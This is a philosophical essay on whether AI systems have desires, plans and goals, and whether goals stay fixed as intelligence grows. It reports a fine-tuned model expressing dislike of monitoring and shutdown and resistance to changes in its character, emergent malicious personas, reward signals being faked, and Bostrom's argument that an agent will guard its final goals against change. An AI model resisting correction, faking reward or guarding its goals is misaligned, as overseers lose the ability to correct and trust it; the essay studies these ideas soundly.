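Theories of desire based on action have trouble with desires that nobody can act on. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who care deeply about the weather but can't do anything, or even try to. If they really hope for sunshine, desire can't be a disposition to act. Pleasure isn't a reliable sign of desire either. A review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports research in which people greatly want an addictive drug that they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy.

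In the 2014 book discussed in that review, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder conclude that desire usually causes action and pleasure, but that desire itself belongs to the brain's reward system. On their view, wanting something for its own sake means being built so that representing it as the case contributes to the signal that drives learning from reward. Addiction supports this view because it shows wanting without pleasure. But drugs also produce the reward signal artificially, so the theory may imply that an addict cares about the drug far more than about anything else in his life, which seems a harsh judgement on someone whose reward system is malfunctioning.

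In reinforcement learning, the part that registers the reward is usually outside the network. This complicates applying Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, which defines desire by reward learning and so ought to suit reinforcement learning better than any other theory. In CoinRun, the game's code detected that the character had reached the coin and issued the reward, and the network alone ran past coins. If anything in that setup wanted coins in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense, it was the network and the scoring code together.

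The theory also implies, oddly, that if two copies of a chess network played identically but only one was still learning from reward, at most that one would have desires. A language model whose weights no longer change would have none either, because it can learn from what a user tells it, but no reward drives that learning. A defender could accept this and say that the finished network only carries out what an earlier system wanted. But if an injury stopped a woman from learning from reward, and she still planned and worked for her children's safety, few people would conclude that she no longer wanted them to be safe.

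*Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (Butlin, 2024) asks whether reinforcement learning systems are agents at all. Butlin argues that they meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, since they act on an environment and improve by learning from the results. Those that use a model of the environment to search ahead may also act for reasons. This puts the important difference in the same place as the corridor example, between an agent that repeats actions that were rewarded and one that works out which actions will be. Leela's network and the Sokoban player make it less clear which kind of agent a system is, since they look ahead even though nobody gave them a planner.

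### The wanton

Harry Frankfurt thought that being a person takes more than acting for reasons. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he compares two addicts who both crave a drug. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to quit to be the one that moves him to act. The other may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one moves him to act. Frankfurt calls the second addict a wanton, and says that animals and very young children are wantons too.

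Frankfurt's wanton can be excellent at reasoning about how to get whatever he happens to want. He closely fits the picture of intelligence serving a blind drive, so that picture doesn't require a simple mind or a single desire.

Game-playing networks look like what Frankfurt calls wantons, agents that have desires but don't care which of them they act on. When the chess network Leela's tendency toward safer moves overrode a winning sacrifice that its look-ahead had found, there was no evidence that any part of the network favored or opposed that outcome. Turner's imaginary agent, which avoids a blueberry so that it will go on seeking raspberries, is closer to having a desire about its desires. But it protects its desire for raspberries only as a means of getting more of them, whereas Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes sides between two desires he already has.

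A language model will readily say which of its tendencies it approves of, but such statements are easy to produce by training. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes work by Chua and colleagues, who trained a model on just 600 short questions and answers in which it claimed to be conscious. The trained model also expressed a dislike of being monitored and shut down, a desire for autonomy, and resistance to changes in its character, although none of the examples were about these topics. The model may have acquired a new attitude to its own desires along with a new character, or it may equally have been saying what such a character would say. To distinguish these possibilities, it would help to know whether the attitude ever changes which of two competing tendencies the model acts on.

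### Plans

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that beliefs and desires can't explain how people with limited time get anything done. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her sister in Leeds on Friday. Her plan is partial, because she hasn't chosen a train yet. Her decision means she has to work out how to get there, and it rules out having dinner in London that evening. A mere desire would do neither, since she can want the visit and the dinner equally. The decision also saves her from reconsidering the visit every hour. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment of this kind, fairly stable but open to revision if something important changes.

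Computer scientists almost immediately used the idea to build belief-desire-intention agents. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) explains that such a program represents these states explicitly and uses its beliefs to select intentions that will satisfy its desires. Its designers had to decide how often it should reconsider its plans. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsidered repeatedly. The agents moved around a simulated grid where opportunities to score points appeared and disappeared. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast. So when deliberation takes time, it is sometimes intelligent for an agent to stick to a plan and ignore some new information.

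In these programs a desire is a separate item on a list, but it isn't necessarily fixed. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) sets out a formal vocabulary in which beliefs motivate desires, and reasoning can create, change or suppress those desires. So a desire can be easy to locate and still respond to reasons.

The Sokoban network's stored paths are something like plans in Bratman's sense, because the network relies on them from one step to the next. Coding agents fit Bratman's account better. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, they often write out a list of steps and then follow it. It is less clear how firmly they hold to the list. GPT-OSS-20B made detours for keys it had no use for, which a settled plan to reach the goal square should have prevented.

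Some philosophers object that an agent whose goal comes from a user's instructions has no goal of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models are autonomous agents, partly because the models don't generate their own norms or goals. But Aquinas's argument about the hound ran into difficulty here, since a builder who gets her instructions from a client still intends to build the wall. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, give a more useful condition, that an agent's actions must depend on what that individual has learned and done, as a particular cat's habit of pushing mugs off tables depends on its history. They judged that the language models of the time fell short, and suggested adding a program that stores a record of the model's experiences. The agent would then be the network and the program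 together.

### Whose motive is it?

A coding agent consists of a trained network, a program that stores notes and carries out commands, and the helpful assistant character that appears in the network's writing. If one of these wants the tests to pass, which one is it?

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini give an account that fits language agents, in which a program surrounding the model stores the agent's beliefs, plans and goals as written sentences and supplies them to the model when needed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that to believe or desire something is to have a sentence in an inner language that plays the right causal role. Language agents satisfy this rather literally, since their inner language is English. They are also the clearest case of an agent with a separate place for its goal, since anyone can open the file and change it. But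 the sentence has no effect until the network processes it, and the network's training determines what it counts as "helping the user" or "finishing the job".

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour makes sense as the behaviour of something with that desire, whatever is going on inside. In a passage that Congdon quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers admits that this condition is easy to meet, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-desires to cover the flat. The term is useful because it lets us ask what has the quasi-desires before deciding whether they are real desires.

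Chalmers rules out the model because it is an abstract set of numbers that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently across conversations. He also rules out the hardware, because one reply may come from a computer in New York and the next from one in Texas, and each computer handles many conversations at once. An online shopping basket also runs on many machines, yet it remains one basket and keeps its contents. Chalmers therefore chooses the thread, the series of processing steps that each continue the conversation from the previous step, even if the company switches models partway through.

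Congdon objects that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse the quasi-beliefs within a thread, which makes them look more like predictions about a text than like anyone's psychology. Goldstein and Levinstein face the same problem between conversations and offer two possible answers. Each session may produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today doesn't share the goals of the one that wrote poetry yesterday. The network would then be a general ability that takes on a new goal each time. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the sessions, and the network would play chess as a means to it. An experimenter could try to distinguish these views by making it clear to the system that the user would be happier to win, and seeing whether it still tries to beat them.

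Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of animal and machine consciousness, thinks that the lasting companion in a conversation is an illusion, because each step is a separate event connected to the others only by the transcript. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that a character exists in the exchange between user and model, as each predicts the other. They think the character has a mind if attributing one to it gives efficient and accurate predictions that nobody could get from the underlying computation. They use a two-player game of Dungeons & Dragons to show where this test fails to support a mind. The players' characters seem to have beliefs and desires, but the players' two minds explain the game better than four minds would. The same reasoning could apply to a language model, with the network as the player and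 the assistant as the character it plays. Keeling and Street reject this reading, though it is the obvious alternative to theirs.

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch with evidence from inside the network. When a language model produces a word, it draws on both the earlier words and the stored internal activity from them. Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which a model called Qwen 3 32B had gradually drifted into claiming to be conscious. Without changing the transcript, they shifted the stored activity at the model's own past words by about 15% towards that of the ordinary assistant. They then asked each version ten times who it was. The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a language model every time. This was one conversation with one model, and they call the result preliminary, but it shows that something besides the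 transcript was sustaining the character.

Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the character, or persona, is a serious candidate for what has a motive. They report work by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and measured the average internal activity for each. Four dimensions were enough to account for 70% of the variation among the roles in one model, but another needed nineteen. Training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can shift it towards a generally malicious character that also gives bad medical advice. Beckmann and Butlin think that so little training can't have created all that behaviour and must have opened up routes that were already in the network.

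Gilg and colleagues found an internal signal that is strong when the ordinary assistant gets a creative writing task and weak when someone asks it for a phishing email. When the model plays a malicious character, the same signal is strong for phishing. The two characters therefore seem to share a mechanism for preferring things, and the character determines what it favours. On its own, this finding fits the goal slot, where one adjustment changes the values and leaves the skills the same. But other work that Beckmann and Butlin cite finds that the signal for whether a claim is true also varies with the character. If that holds up, changing the character changes how the model represents the facts as well as what it pursues, much as Katsafanas's aggressive man sees a rude cashier where others see a tired one.

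Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether the mind lasts for one conversation, ends when the character changes, or is shared by all the appearances of one character. What has the motivation also depends on the theory. Smith's dispositions fit the character best, because behaviour is consistent at that level. Reward learning belongs to the whole training setup, and a coding agent's plan depends on both the network and the program that stores the text. The table leaves this question aside and shows only whether something in the system meets each requirement.

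| Account | What it requires | Game-playing network | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Smith | A disposition to bring something about, guided by beliefs | Sokoban player yes, CoinRun agent doubtful | Yes within a task, but sensitive to wording |
| Quinn | Seeing something good in the action | No evidence | Unclear; some signals resemble evaluations |
| Anscombe | Knowing what the action is for | Apparently not | Partly, when a stated plan guides the action |
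| Sterelny | A goal represented in a form that planning can use | Sokoban player partly | Yes, for goals in its instructions |
| Spurrett | Representing what each option is worth | Yes, if it learns values | Unclear |
| Millikan | One representation that describes and directs | Yes, in the Sokoban paths | Possibly, as with useless keys |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | Representations that drive learning from reward | During training at most | During training at most |
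| Butlin | Learning from the results of acting; for reasons, also searching ahead | Yes; reasons only if it looks ahead | Plausible where reinforcement learning shaped it |
| Frankfurt | Caring which desire wins | No | It says so, with little other evidence |
| Bratman | Partial plans that are fairly stable | Sokoban player to some extent | Yes, though it can be distracted |

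## Can a goal be separated from the ways of pursuing it?

Bratman's traveller decides to visit her sister and then works out which train to take. This description separates her goal from the means of pursuing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* calls someone instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends, and discusses the "Humean" thesis that this is the only kind of practical rationality. If that thesis is right, reasoning can help her choose a train but cannot show her that the visit is worth making.

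Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* treats the same distinction as a way to keep track of value. An event's terminal value usually doesn't depend on what happens later, while its instrumental value depends on what it leads to. Anyone who adds up the value of the flour, the oven and the pleasure of eating the bread is therefore likely to count the same good several times. Some philosophers think this distinction misdescribes how people decide what to do. If they are right, the goal slot is a poor model of people, and perhaps of some machines.

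### Dewey and the roast pig

The American philosopher John Dewey held that an end is part of what a person is doing now. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) he compares it to the stars a sailor steers by, which help him to sail even though he isn't trying to reach them. Similarly, a woman who plans to build a house uses her picture of the finished house to decide what to order and where to dig. If she learns that the ground is wet and that a cellar would cost as much as everything above it, she changes the picture. The cost of the means has then changed what she is trying to build as well as how she builds it.

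Dewey's best-known argument, in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), uses a comic essay by Charles Lamb about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners burn their fingers touching the pigs, put their fingers in their mouths and love the taste. From then on, people who want pork build a house, shut some pigs in it and set it on fire. Dewey argues that if an end had value apart from the means, this would not be absurd, since these people get exactly what they want.

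A believer in fixed ends can reasonably reply that these people also want somewhere to live. An agent that has both pork and housing as ends, with a weight for each, will see that a dinner isn't worth a house. It will look for a less destructive fire while valuing pork as much as before. So the story shows that people have more than one end, but not that their ends change.

Dewey's point about where the weights come from is harder to answer. People who have never lost a house to fire may not know how much they would mind, and may find out only when it happens. Someone who believes in fixed ends can say that the weight was there all along and the fire revealed it. Even if that is right, nobody could have written the weight down beforehand, not even the owners. An engineer who wanted to put their goals into a machine would have the same difficulty whether the fire revealed the weight or created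 it.

### A good holiday

Some goals are too vague for anyone to start looking for ways to achieve them. Suppose a couple have two weeks free in June and want a good holiday. They look at cheap flights to Crete, and she realizes she is dreading two weeks on a beach. He remembers that their best holiday was a wet week walking in Wales. They decide they want to walk and to sleep in the same bed every night. Then they look at guesthouses in the Alps and find that they would need a car to reach most of the walks from any one village. Neither of them likes driving on mountain roads, so they give up on staying in one place and plan a route between villages with railway stations.

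By now "a good holiday" means something that neither of them could have described at the start, and facts about roads and railways helped settle this. Their train tickets are an ordinary means of getting to the mountains. But walking is what their good holiday consists of, not something that causes a good holiday later. David Wiggins argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975) that much practical thinking is a search for what would count as achieving an end, and that Aristotle's account of deliberation leaves room for this.

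Henry Richardson developed this idea at length in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). On his account, specifying an end means narrowing it, so that whatever satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. The narrower version can include where, when and how to pursue the end, and by what means. A goal can therefore come to include strategy just because somebody has thought about it, without any training or natural selection. The couple, for example, started out wanting a good holiday and now want to walk from station to station.

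We can always describe the couple as having had one fixed goal, to enjoy themselves, and having learned what would achieve it. This is true in a way, but the goal explains very little. Before they started talking, wanting to enjoy themselves gave them no reason to prefer Wales to Crete, unless they already had a complete ranking of holidays in their heads and were slowly uncovering it. Perhaps people do have such rankings of food, but it is less plausible that the couple had already ranked a kind of holiday neither of them had thought of.

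### What counts as a paperclip?

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen applies specification to machines. He responds to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which made famous the example of a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Petersen points out that even "maximise paperclips" is vague. Do staples count? Does a clip 20 nanometres long count, even though it could never hold a sheet of paper? What about an ordinary clip that nobody will ever use, because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips? If a clip has to have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous.

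Programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to settle some itself. Petersen thinks this raises a puzzle, which he traces to Hume. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, it must be judging that goal by some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

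Petersen's solution is to let the machine judge by overall coherence, meaning how well all its beliefs and goals fit together, where any of them can be revised. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) compares this to planning the tables at a wedding. The planner scores each pair of guests on how well they get on, then tries different arrangements to raise the total, without treating any guest's place as fixed.

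The same paper discusses a harder case, that of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia University who had a job offer from Harvard. When a colleague suggested that he apply his own theories, he is said to have replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious," but he and his wife did score the two jobs on ten objectives. Petersen invents figures for three of the objectives, shown here with the totals they give under different weights.

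| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain total | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

The scores alone couldn't determine the choice, because the result depended on the weights, which the Raiffas hadn't been given. After calculating the scores, they acted for a week as though they had decided, and paid attention to how they slept. Dewey would have approved, because they were using a trial of the means to correct their idea of the end.

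Coherence may not escape Hume's puzzle. In the earlier paper, Petersen calls it too formal to be a goal. In the later one, he allows that maximal coherence could be called the agent's true and unlearnable final goal, which concedes most of what Hume's side claims. This weakens his position less than it seems to, because coherence alone doesn't favor any particular goal. He cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims at as much suffering as possible. The content has to come from goals the agent already has, and coherence only helps the agent develop them.

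Bostrom describes the process differently. Suppose engineers tell a machine to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The machine can't open it, so it guesses what the values are and assigns each guess a probability, say 3% to one set of values and 17% to another. In the meantime it acts on the weighted average. Bostrom says that learning changes the machine's beliefs about its goal but not the goal itself. That seems right in this case, because somebody has already written the answer down. Nobody has done that for the couple planning their holiday. Petersen is content to call both cases learning, but the difference affects whether goals can be separated from intelligence. The machine's intelligence serves a fixed goal, whereas the couple's thinking helps to make the goal.

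An agent that can specify its own goal may do so in a way that makes the goal easy to achieve. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. Similarly, a machine that gets to decide what counts as a paperclip has an incentive to choose something easy to make. The couple's change of plan differs from the fox's because they gave up the single bed on account of the roads but kept the walking, and they would have noticed if they had talked themselves into a holiday that bored them. Petersen wants to give machines a similar check by rewarding them in several independent ways. A paperclip machine might receive rewards for the sight of clips, the feel of wire passing through it and the sound of clips landing on the pile. It could fool its camera with a photograph, but the photograph wouldn't produce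 the sound. This makes cheating harder but not impossible, since a machine clever enough to fake one signal might learn to fake them all.

### From coherence to ethics

The 2016 paper has a more ambitious aim, which is to show that a superintelligent machine might become ethical merely by working out what its goal is. Petersen starts with a character of Derek Parfit's who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street calls such a person Hortense and follows her through the week. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she must plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. What looked like a merely peculiar end has ruined her planning. (Street also describes someone who can plan perfectly well because on Tuesdays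 he really is calm about pain, so a peculiar end need not have this effect.)

Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to treat the goals of its future selves as continuous with its own. A machine that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants. It will also see that its relation to its designers is much like its descendants' relation to it, so it will interpret its goal by what the designers wanted, presumably useful paperclips. The designers' goals are mixed up with other people's. Petersen thinks a machine that looks for coherence among all these goals is already reasoning ethically, or nearly so.

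The step from descendants back to designers is weak. An agent can want its successors to share its goals without wanting to share its predecessors' goals. Scott Alexander understands what evolution "designed" his sex drive for but doesn't adopt that purpose as his own. A machine with a vague goal has somewhat more reason than he does to consult its makers, since it has to decide about the staples somehow. But it could also choose the reading that best fits its other goals, and those need not include doing what its makers want. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

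He also admits that the argument fails for a goal that is simple enough to write down. An engineer might define a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, each to a stated tolerance, without including anything about how to make one. If a machine could become superintelligent with that goal, Petersen says, we would still be in serious trouble. Chess programs already have goals of this sort. The rules define checkmate exactly, so AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, never has to ask what winning consists in. It learned to value its queen, but only as a means, and it will give the queen up for a win. Petersen wonders whether a goal depends partly on the means available for it, so that no really resourceful agent could have a simple one, but he offers this only as a guess. (Whether a simple goal would survive growing intelligence is a separate question.)

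So only some goals have a specification. A goal can be completely separate from the know-how for pursuing it if there is an exact test of whether the agent has succeeded. Otherwise, an agent can hardly pursue the goal without adding to it.

### Doing mathematics mathematically

In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people have practices, such as mathematics, friendship or athletics, rather than final goals. He borrows the term "practice" from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre and uses it to mean a self-developing, self-sustaining network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions. A mathematician who cares about mathematics wants there to be more good mathematics, and she tries to bring this about by doing good mathematics. Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly".

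His main evidence is an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao on what makes mathematics good. Tao lists many qualities, including elegance, rigour, clear exposition and the solution of hard problems, and observes that work with some of them tends to lead to work with the others. His example is Szemerédi's theorem, which concerns evenly spaced runs of numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975 that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, contains such runs of every length. A tool from his proof became important in the study of networks, and later mathematicians found quite different proofs using methods from other fields. Tao and Ben Green built on this work to prove that the primes contain runs of every length. Tao thinks the best mathematics is part of a longer story like this one, and that mathematicians have an indefinable sense that a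 piece of work is "on to something".

Grietzer thinks it is artificial to split this into a list of valuable results and a theory about which work leads to more of them. Under that split, the sense of being on to something would be a means to elegant proofs and strong theorems. He proposes that good mathematics is a real thing to aim at only because the mathematical actions that are best as mathematics are also roughly the best at producing more good mathematics. He calls this the material efficacy condition. It covers only mathematical actions, and it holds only in ordinary circumstances. If a billionaire offered 100 billion dollars for mathematical research on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, doing the long division would be the mathematical action that led to the most good mathematics, but it would still not be good mathematics itself.

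This leads Grietzer to reverse Arbital's reasoning about what is valuable in itself. Suppose that freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable. Grietzer takes this as evidence that freedom is worth caring about for itself, as part of a whole whose parts support one another, whereas a philosopher who wants to avoid double counting may conclude that freedom is valuable only as a means to health and comfort. Grietzer thinks people already argue his way. For example, someone who defends quantum physics by mentioning lasers doesn't mean that quantum physics is valuable only because it led to lasers.

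He is probably right about the physicists, but plenty of bad things sustain themselves too. In a blood feud, each killing gives the other family a reason to kill and teaches the young men of both families how to do it, so "promote revenge vengefully" would satisfy the condition. Grietzer doesn't claim that the condition is enough to make a practice good, and he grants that some forms of "anti-excellence" spread themselves. So we can't tell which things are good just from the support they give one another, and that support is better evidence that a practice will last than that it is good.

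The argument about method is stronger. If scientists each wanted as much scientific truth as possible and would use any means to spread what they believed, some would invent data for a theory they were sure of, and others would bribe editors. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright for the point that a community devoted to maximising truth would predictably behave this way. If scientists instead influence the future of science only by submitting good work, other scientists can discover which of them were wrong, so the restriction on means protects the goal from their mistakes.

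### A rule for kindness

Kindness and honesty have no field of their own as mathematics does, since a person can do almost anything kindly or unkindly. For such qualities Grietzer suggests a decision rule with two terms. With K for the kindness of an act a, we can write it as

$$U(a) = f\big(K(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{kindness of the agent's later acts} \mid a]\big)$$

Both terms have a maximum, and the maximum for g is lower. Suppose present kindness can count for up to 10 points and future kindness for up to 3. A nurse at the end of a long shift has a frightened patient and must choose among three acts.

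| Act | Present | Future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the patient at once for an evening course on compassionate care | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sit with him all night and be exhausted and irritable tomorrow | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Sit with him for an hour, find a colleague to take over and get some sleep | 7 | 3 | 10 |

She gives up one point of present kindness in the third act because it gains two points in the future. But the course can't win however much good it would do, since future kindness never counts for more than 3. In general, no benefit to her future kindness can make up for a loss of more than 3 points now. A nurse who simply added up all the kindness she would ever show would go to the course if it improved the rest of her career enough. (Grietzer mentions a fuller version with a third term, for the future kindness of other people.)

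One drawback of the ceiling is that if the nurse can already expect a fairly kind future, g is close to 3 and she has almost no reason to make that future kinder. Grietzer answers that if kindness satisfies the material efficacy condition, there will nearly always be acts like the third one, very kind now and good for future kindness, so the loss will usually be small. He welcomes the loss in unusual circumstances, because he would not trust an agent that was ready to do something cruel today for the sake of enormous kindness later. Such an agent's idea of kindness has probably gone wrong.

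A more basic objection is that the nurse is still maximizing a utility function, since she picks the act with the highest score. Grietzer agrees that she can be described this way, and says the same is true of any policy. He uses "consequentialist" for an agent that places little value on whether it performs a particular act, if everything else in the history of the world stays the same. If two histories differ only in that the nurse snaps at a patient who forgets it immediately, a consequentialist would value them about equally, but the two-term rule scores them several points apart. The distinction therefore remains even when the nurse is described as maximizing utility. Grietzer adds that the utility function needed to describe her looks unnatural, because it refers to complicated relations between acts and their results.

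Even so, an engineer could put the two-term rule into a goal slot and leave a general planner to find the act that scores best. The rule limits the means without containing any know-how. K, the rating itself, would be hard to separate from know-how, because rating the nurse's acts takes a good deal of knowledge about tired nurses and frightened patients, and rating mathematics takes a mathematician's expertise. According to Tao, mathematicians also have to keep revising their idea of what would be good in a field as the field changes. A mathematician who lost her sense of which ideas are promising would lose both part of her goal and much of her ability to find proofs. This is the most convincing form of the second picture of a goal. It needn't apply to every machine that does mathematics, though, because a program can check whether a formal proof is correct without any sense of whether it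 is interesting.

### Where does mathematics stop?

A machine with the goal "promote mathematics mathematically" wouldn't bribe editors, but it would have to do some things besides proving theorems. Is a mathematician doing mathematics when she picks up her pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines to help her concentrate? Grietzer asks the same about an AI system that opens a programming tool, searches the web for papers or "harvests Earth for compute". He thinks these questions are difficult but have answers. A practice may have enough internal unity, as an organism does, for us to distinguish its own development from outside help.

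Grietzer assigns outside help to what he calls support practices. A good couples' therapist, for example, helps a relationship without taking part in it, and her work has standards of its own. But the same problem arises for them. A therapist AI on Mars might serve one couple very well and still dismantle the Earth to get the computing power to serve them better. Grietzer's remedy is to require general virtues as well, so that the machine does whatever it does kindly, honestly and peacefully.

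That is a reasonable answer, but it means that his mathematician's safety depends on kindness rather than on the love of mathematics, and the kindness is only as good as the rating of kindness that training produces. An agent that has learned to approve of acts that look kind would sincerely follow "promote kindness kindly" and get it wrong, just as the agent in the maze went to the red furniture. Grietzer sketches how training might improve the rating. Each trained model would be the basis for a new judge, and human experts would assess how well that judge understands kindness. He reports no experiment testing this.

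### Cakes and kitchens

In *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell reach a related view by looking at means. They imagine a man who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. He wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But he has no cocoa, so he has to go out and buy some. Until he has baked the cake, he would mind if the oven melted or if he smashed the eggs on his way out, because the cake still needs them. The goal of getting cocoa therefore comes with unstated constraints that the goal of baking the cake lacks.

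Their second example is a chef whose only final goal is the long-term success of her restaurant. While making a cake for one customer, she avoids wasting ingredients that might go into any of a hundred dishes, because she doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will want. She puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Nearly every dish needs clean plates and counter space, so she keeps them free for the others, while a chef who wanted only her own cake might take as much of both as she could.

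Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether a mind needs a final goal. They would like to build an AI system whose goals are all of the chef's kind. It would avoid interfering with things that most plans depend on, behave predictably and make it easy for people to see what it was doing. They think this might amount to corrigibility, which means letting people correct the system or shut it down.

The cake example compares a baker who has one final goal with the same baker when he has several things to look after. Most people with final goals have more than one. Someone who wants a cake and is also fond of her kitchen will protect the oven whether or not the cake is finished. The baker and Lamb's villagers both went wrong by pursuing one end as if there were no others, and it hardly matters whether that end is final or instrumental.

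Harms, an AI safety researcher, objects that the chefs are considerate because they are all working towards the same ends. Agents who know they share ends have reason to coordinate and to make their actions easy to follow, and he doesn't think we need the idea of an instrumental goal to explain this. He also predicts that an agent with no final goal that cared only about generally useful things would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth answers that it would build them only in ways that didn't interfere with a wide range of other plans, and would leave them available for others to use. Harms found this clarifying, but still suspects that such constraints will be either easy to get round or so strict that the agent can hardly act. A corrigible agent can avoid this dilemma by asking the person in charge, but an agent without a final goal may have nobody to ask.

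Other readers of the post pointed out that the rules of a good kitchen do nothing for the cockroaches. The rules protect what most plans in the kitchen require, and humans might want other things. The rules also disappear in a war, where each side's plan depends on wrecking the other's.

Wentworth and Lorell say that the chef's consideration comes naturally with having an instrumental goal. The agent that kept collecting keys it couldn't use gives some reason to doubt this, because it had learned a means without the limits that come from knowing what the means is for. The chef can limit what she does for her cake because she can think about the restaurant, so an agent would presumably need to represent the larger plan as well as its own part in it. It is hard to say what that larger plan would be in a mind made up entirely of instrumental goals.

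## Do goals change as a system becomes more intelligent?

Suppose an engineer gives a machine an exact definition of a paperclip and the goal of making as many as it can, and the machine then becomes far more intelligent than the engineer. It might keep that goal and get much better at achieving it, or its goal might change along the way. In its original form, the orthogonality thesis is about which machines are possible. It may seem to favour the first outcome, but it leaves open which machines people are likely to build.

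### Bostrom's thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi.

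He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a machine that badly wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they liked.

The thesis resembles Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but it doesn't depend on that view. Even if Hume was wrong, and anyone who fully understood the wrongness of cruelty would want to avoid it, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrode that one, or it might plan superbly without ever understanding what is wrong with cruelty. Bostrom argues similarly about Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Philosophers may call the man irrational, as long as they grant that he can still plan.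 Street's example of Hortense, who had to plot against herself, suggests that some strange goals do interfere with planning, though a desire for paperclips doesn't seem to be one of them.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, observes that his answers to critics rely on the possibility of final goals that are stable and override everything else. Most critics grant that such goals are possible. *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, and that people who could build a human-level AI could give it any of a very broad range of goals, as they could any superintelligence they went on to create. Even if they could, training might still produce some goals far more often than others.

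Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since long before the present systems, distinguishes a stronger version. It holds that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal involves no difficulty beyond whatever difficulty the goal itself involves. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor restates this in terms of the length of computer programs:

$$L(\text{agent}) \approx L(\text{intelligence}) + L(\text{goal}) + c$$

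Here L is the length of the program needed for each thing and c is a constant. The equation in effect expresses Carlsmith's picture of a goal slot beside an engine. Yudkowsky supports it by imagining an alien who pays people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so a mind that simply wanted paperclips could use the same reasoning.

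Bostrom also argues that an intelligent agent will protect its final goals. A machine that wants paperclips can predict that if it came to want staples, it would make staples. That would be a bad result by its present standards, so it has a reason to refuse the change. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which the machine will drop as soon as it finds a better way to make paperclips.

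Bostrom describes several exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others see this, so that they would trust it. It might discard a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. People sometimes decide to have a child although they don't much like children, because they expect to love their own. Bostrom also thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are.

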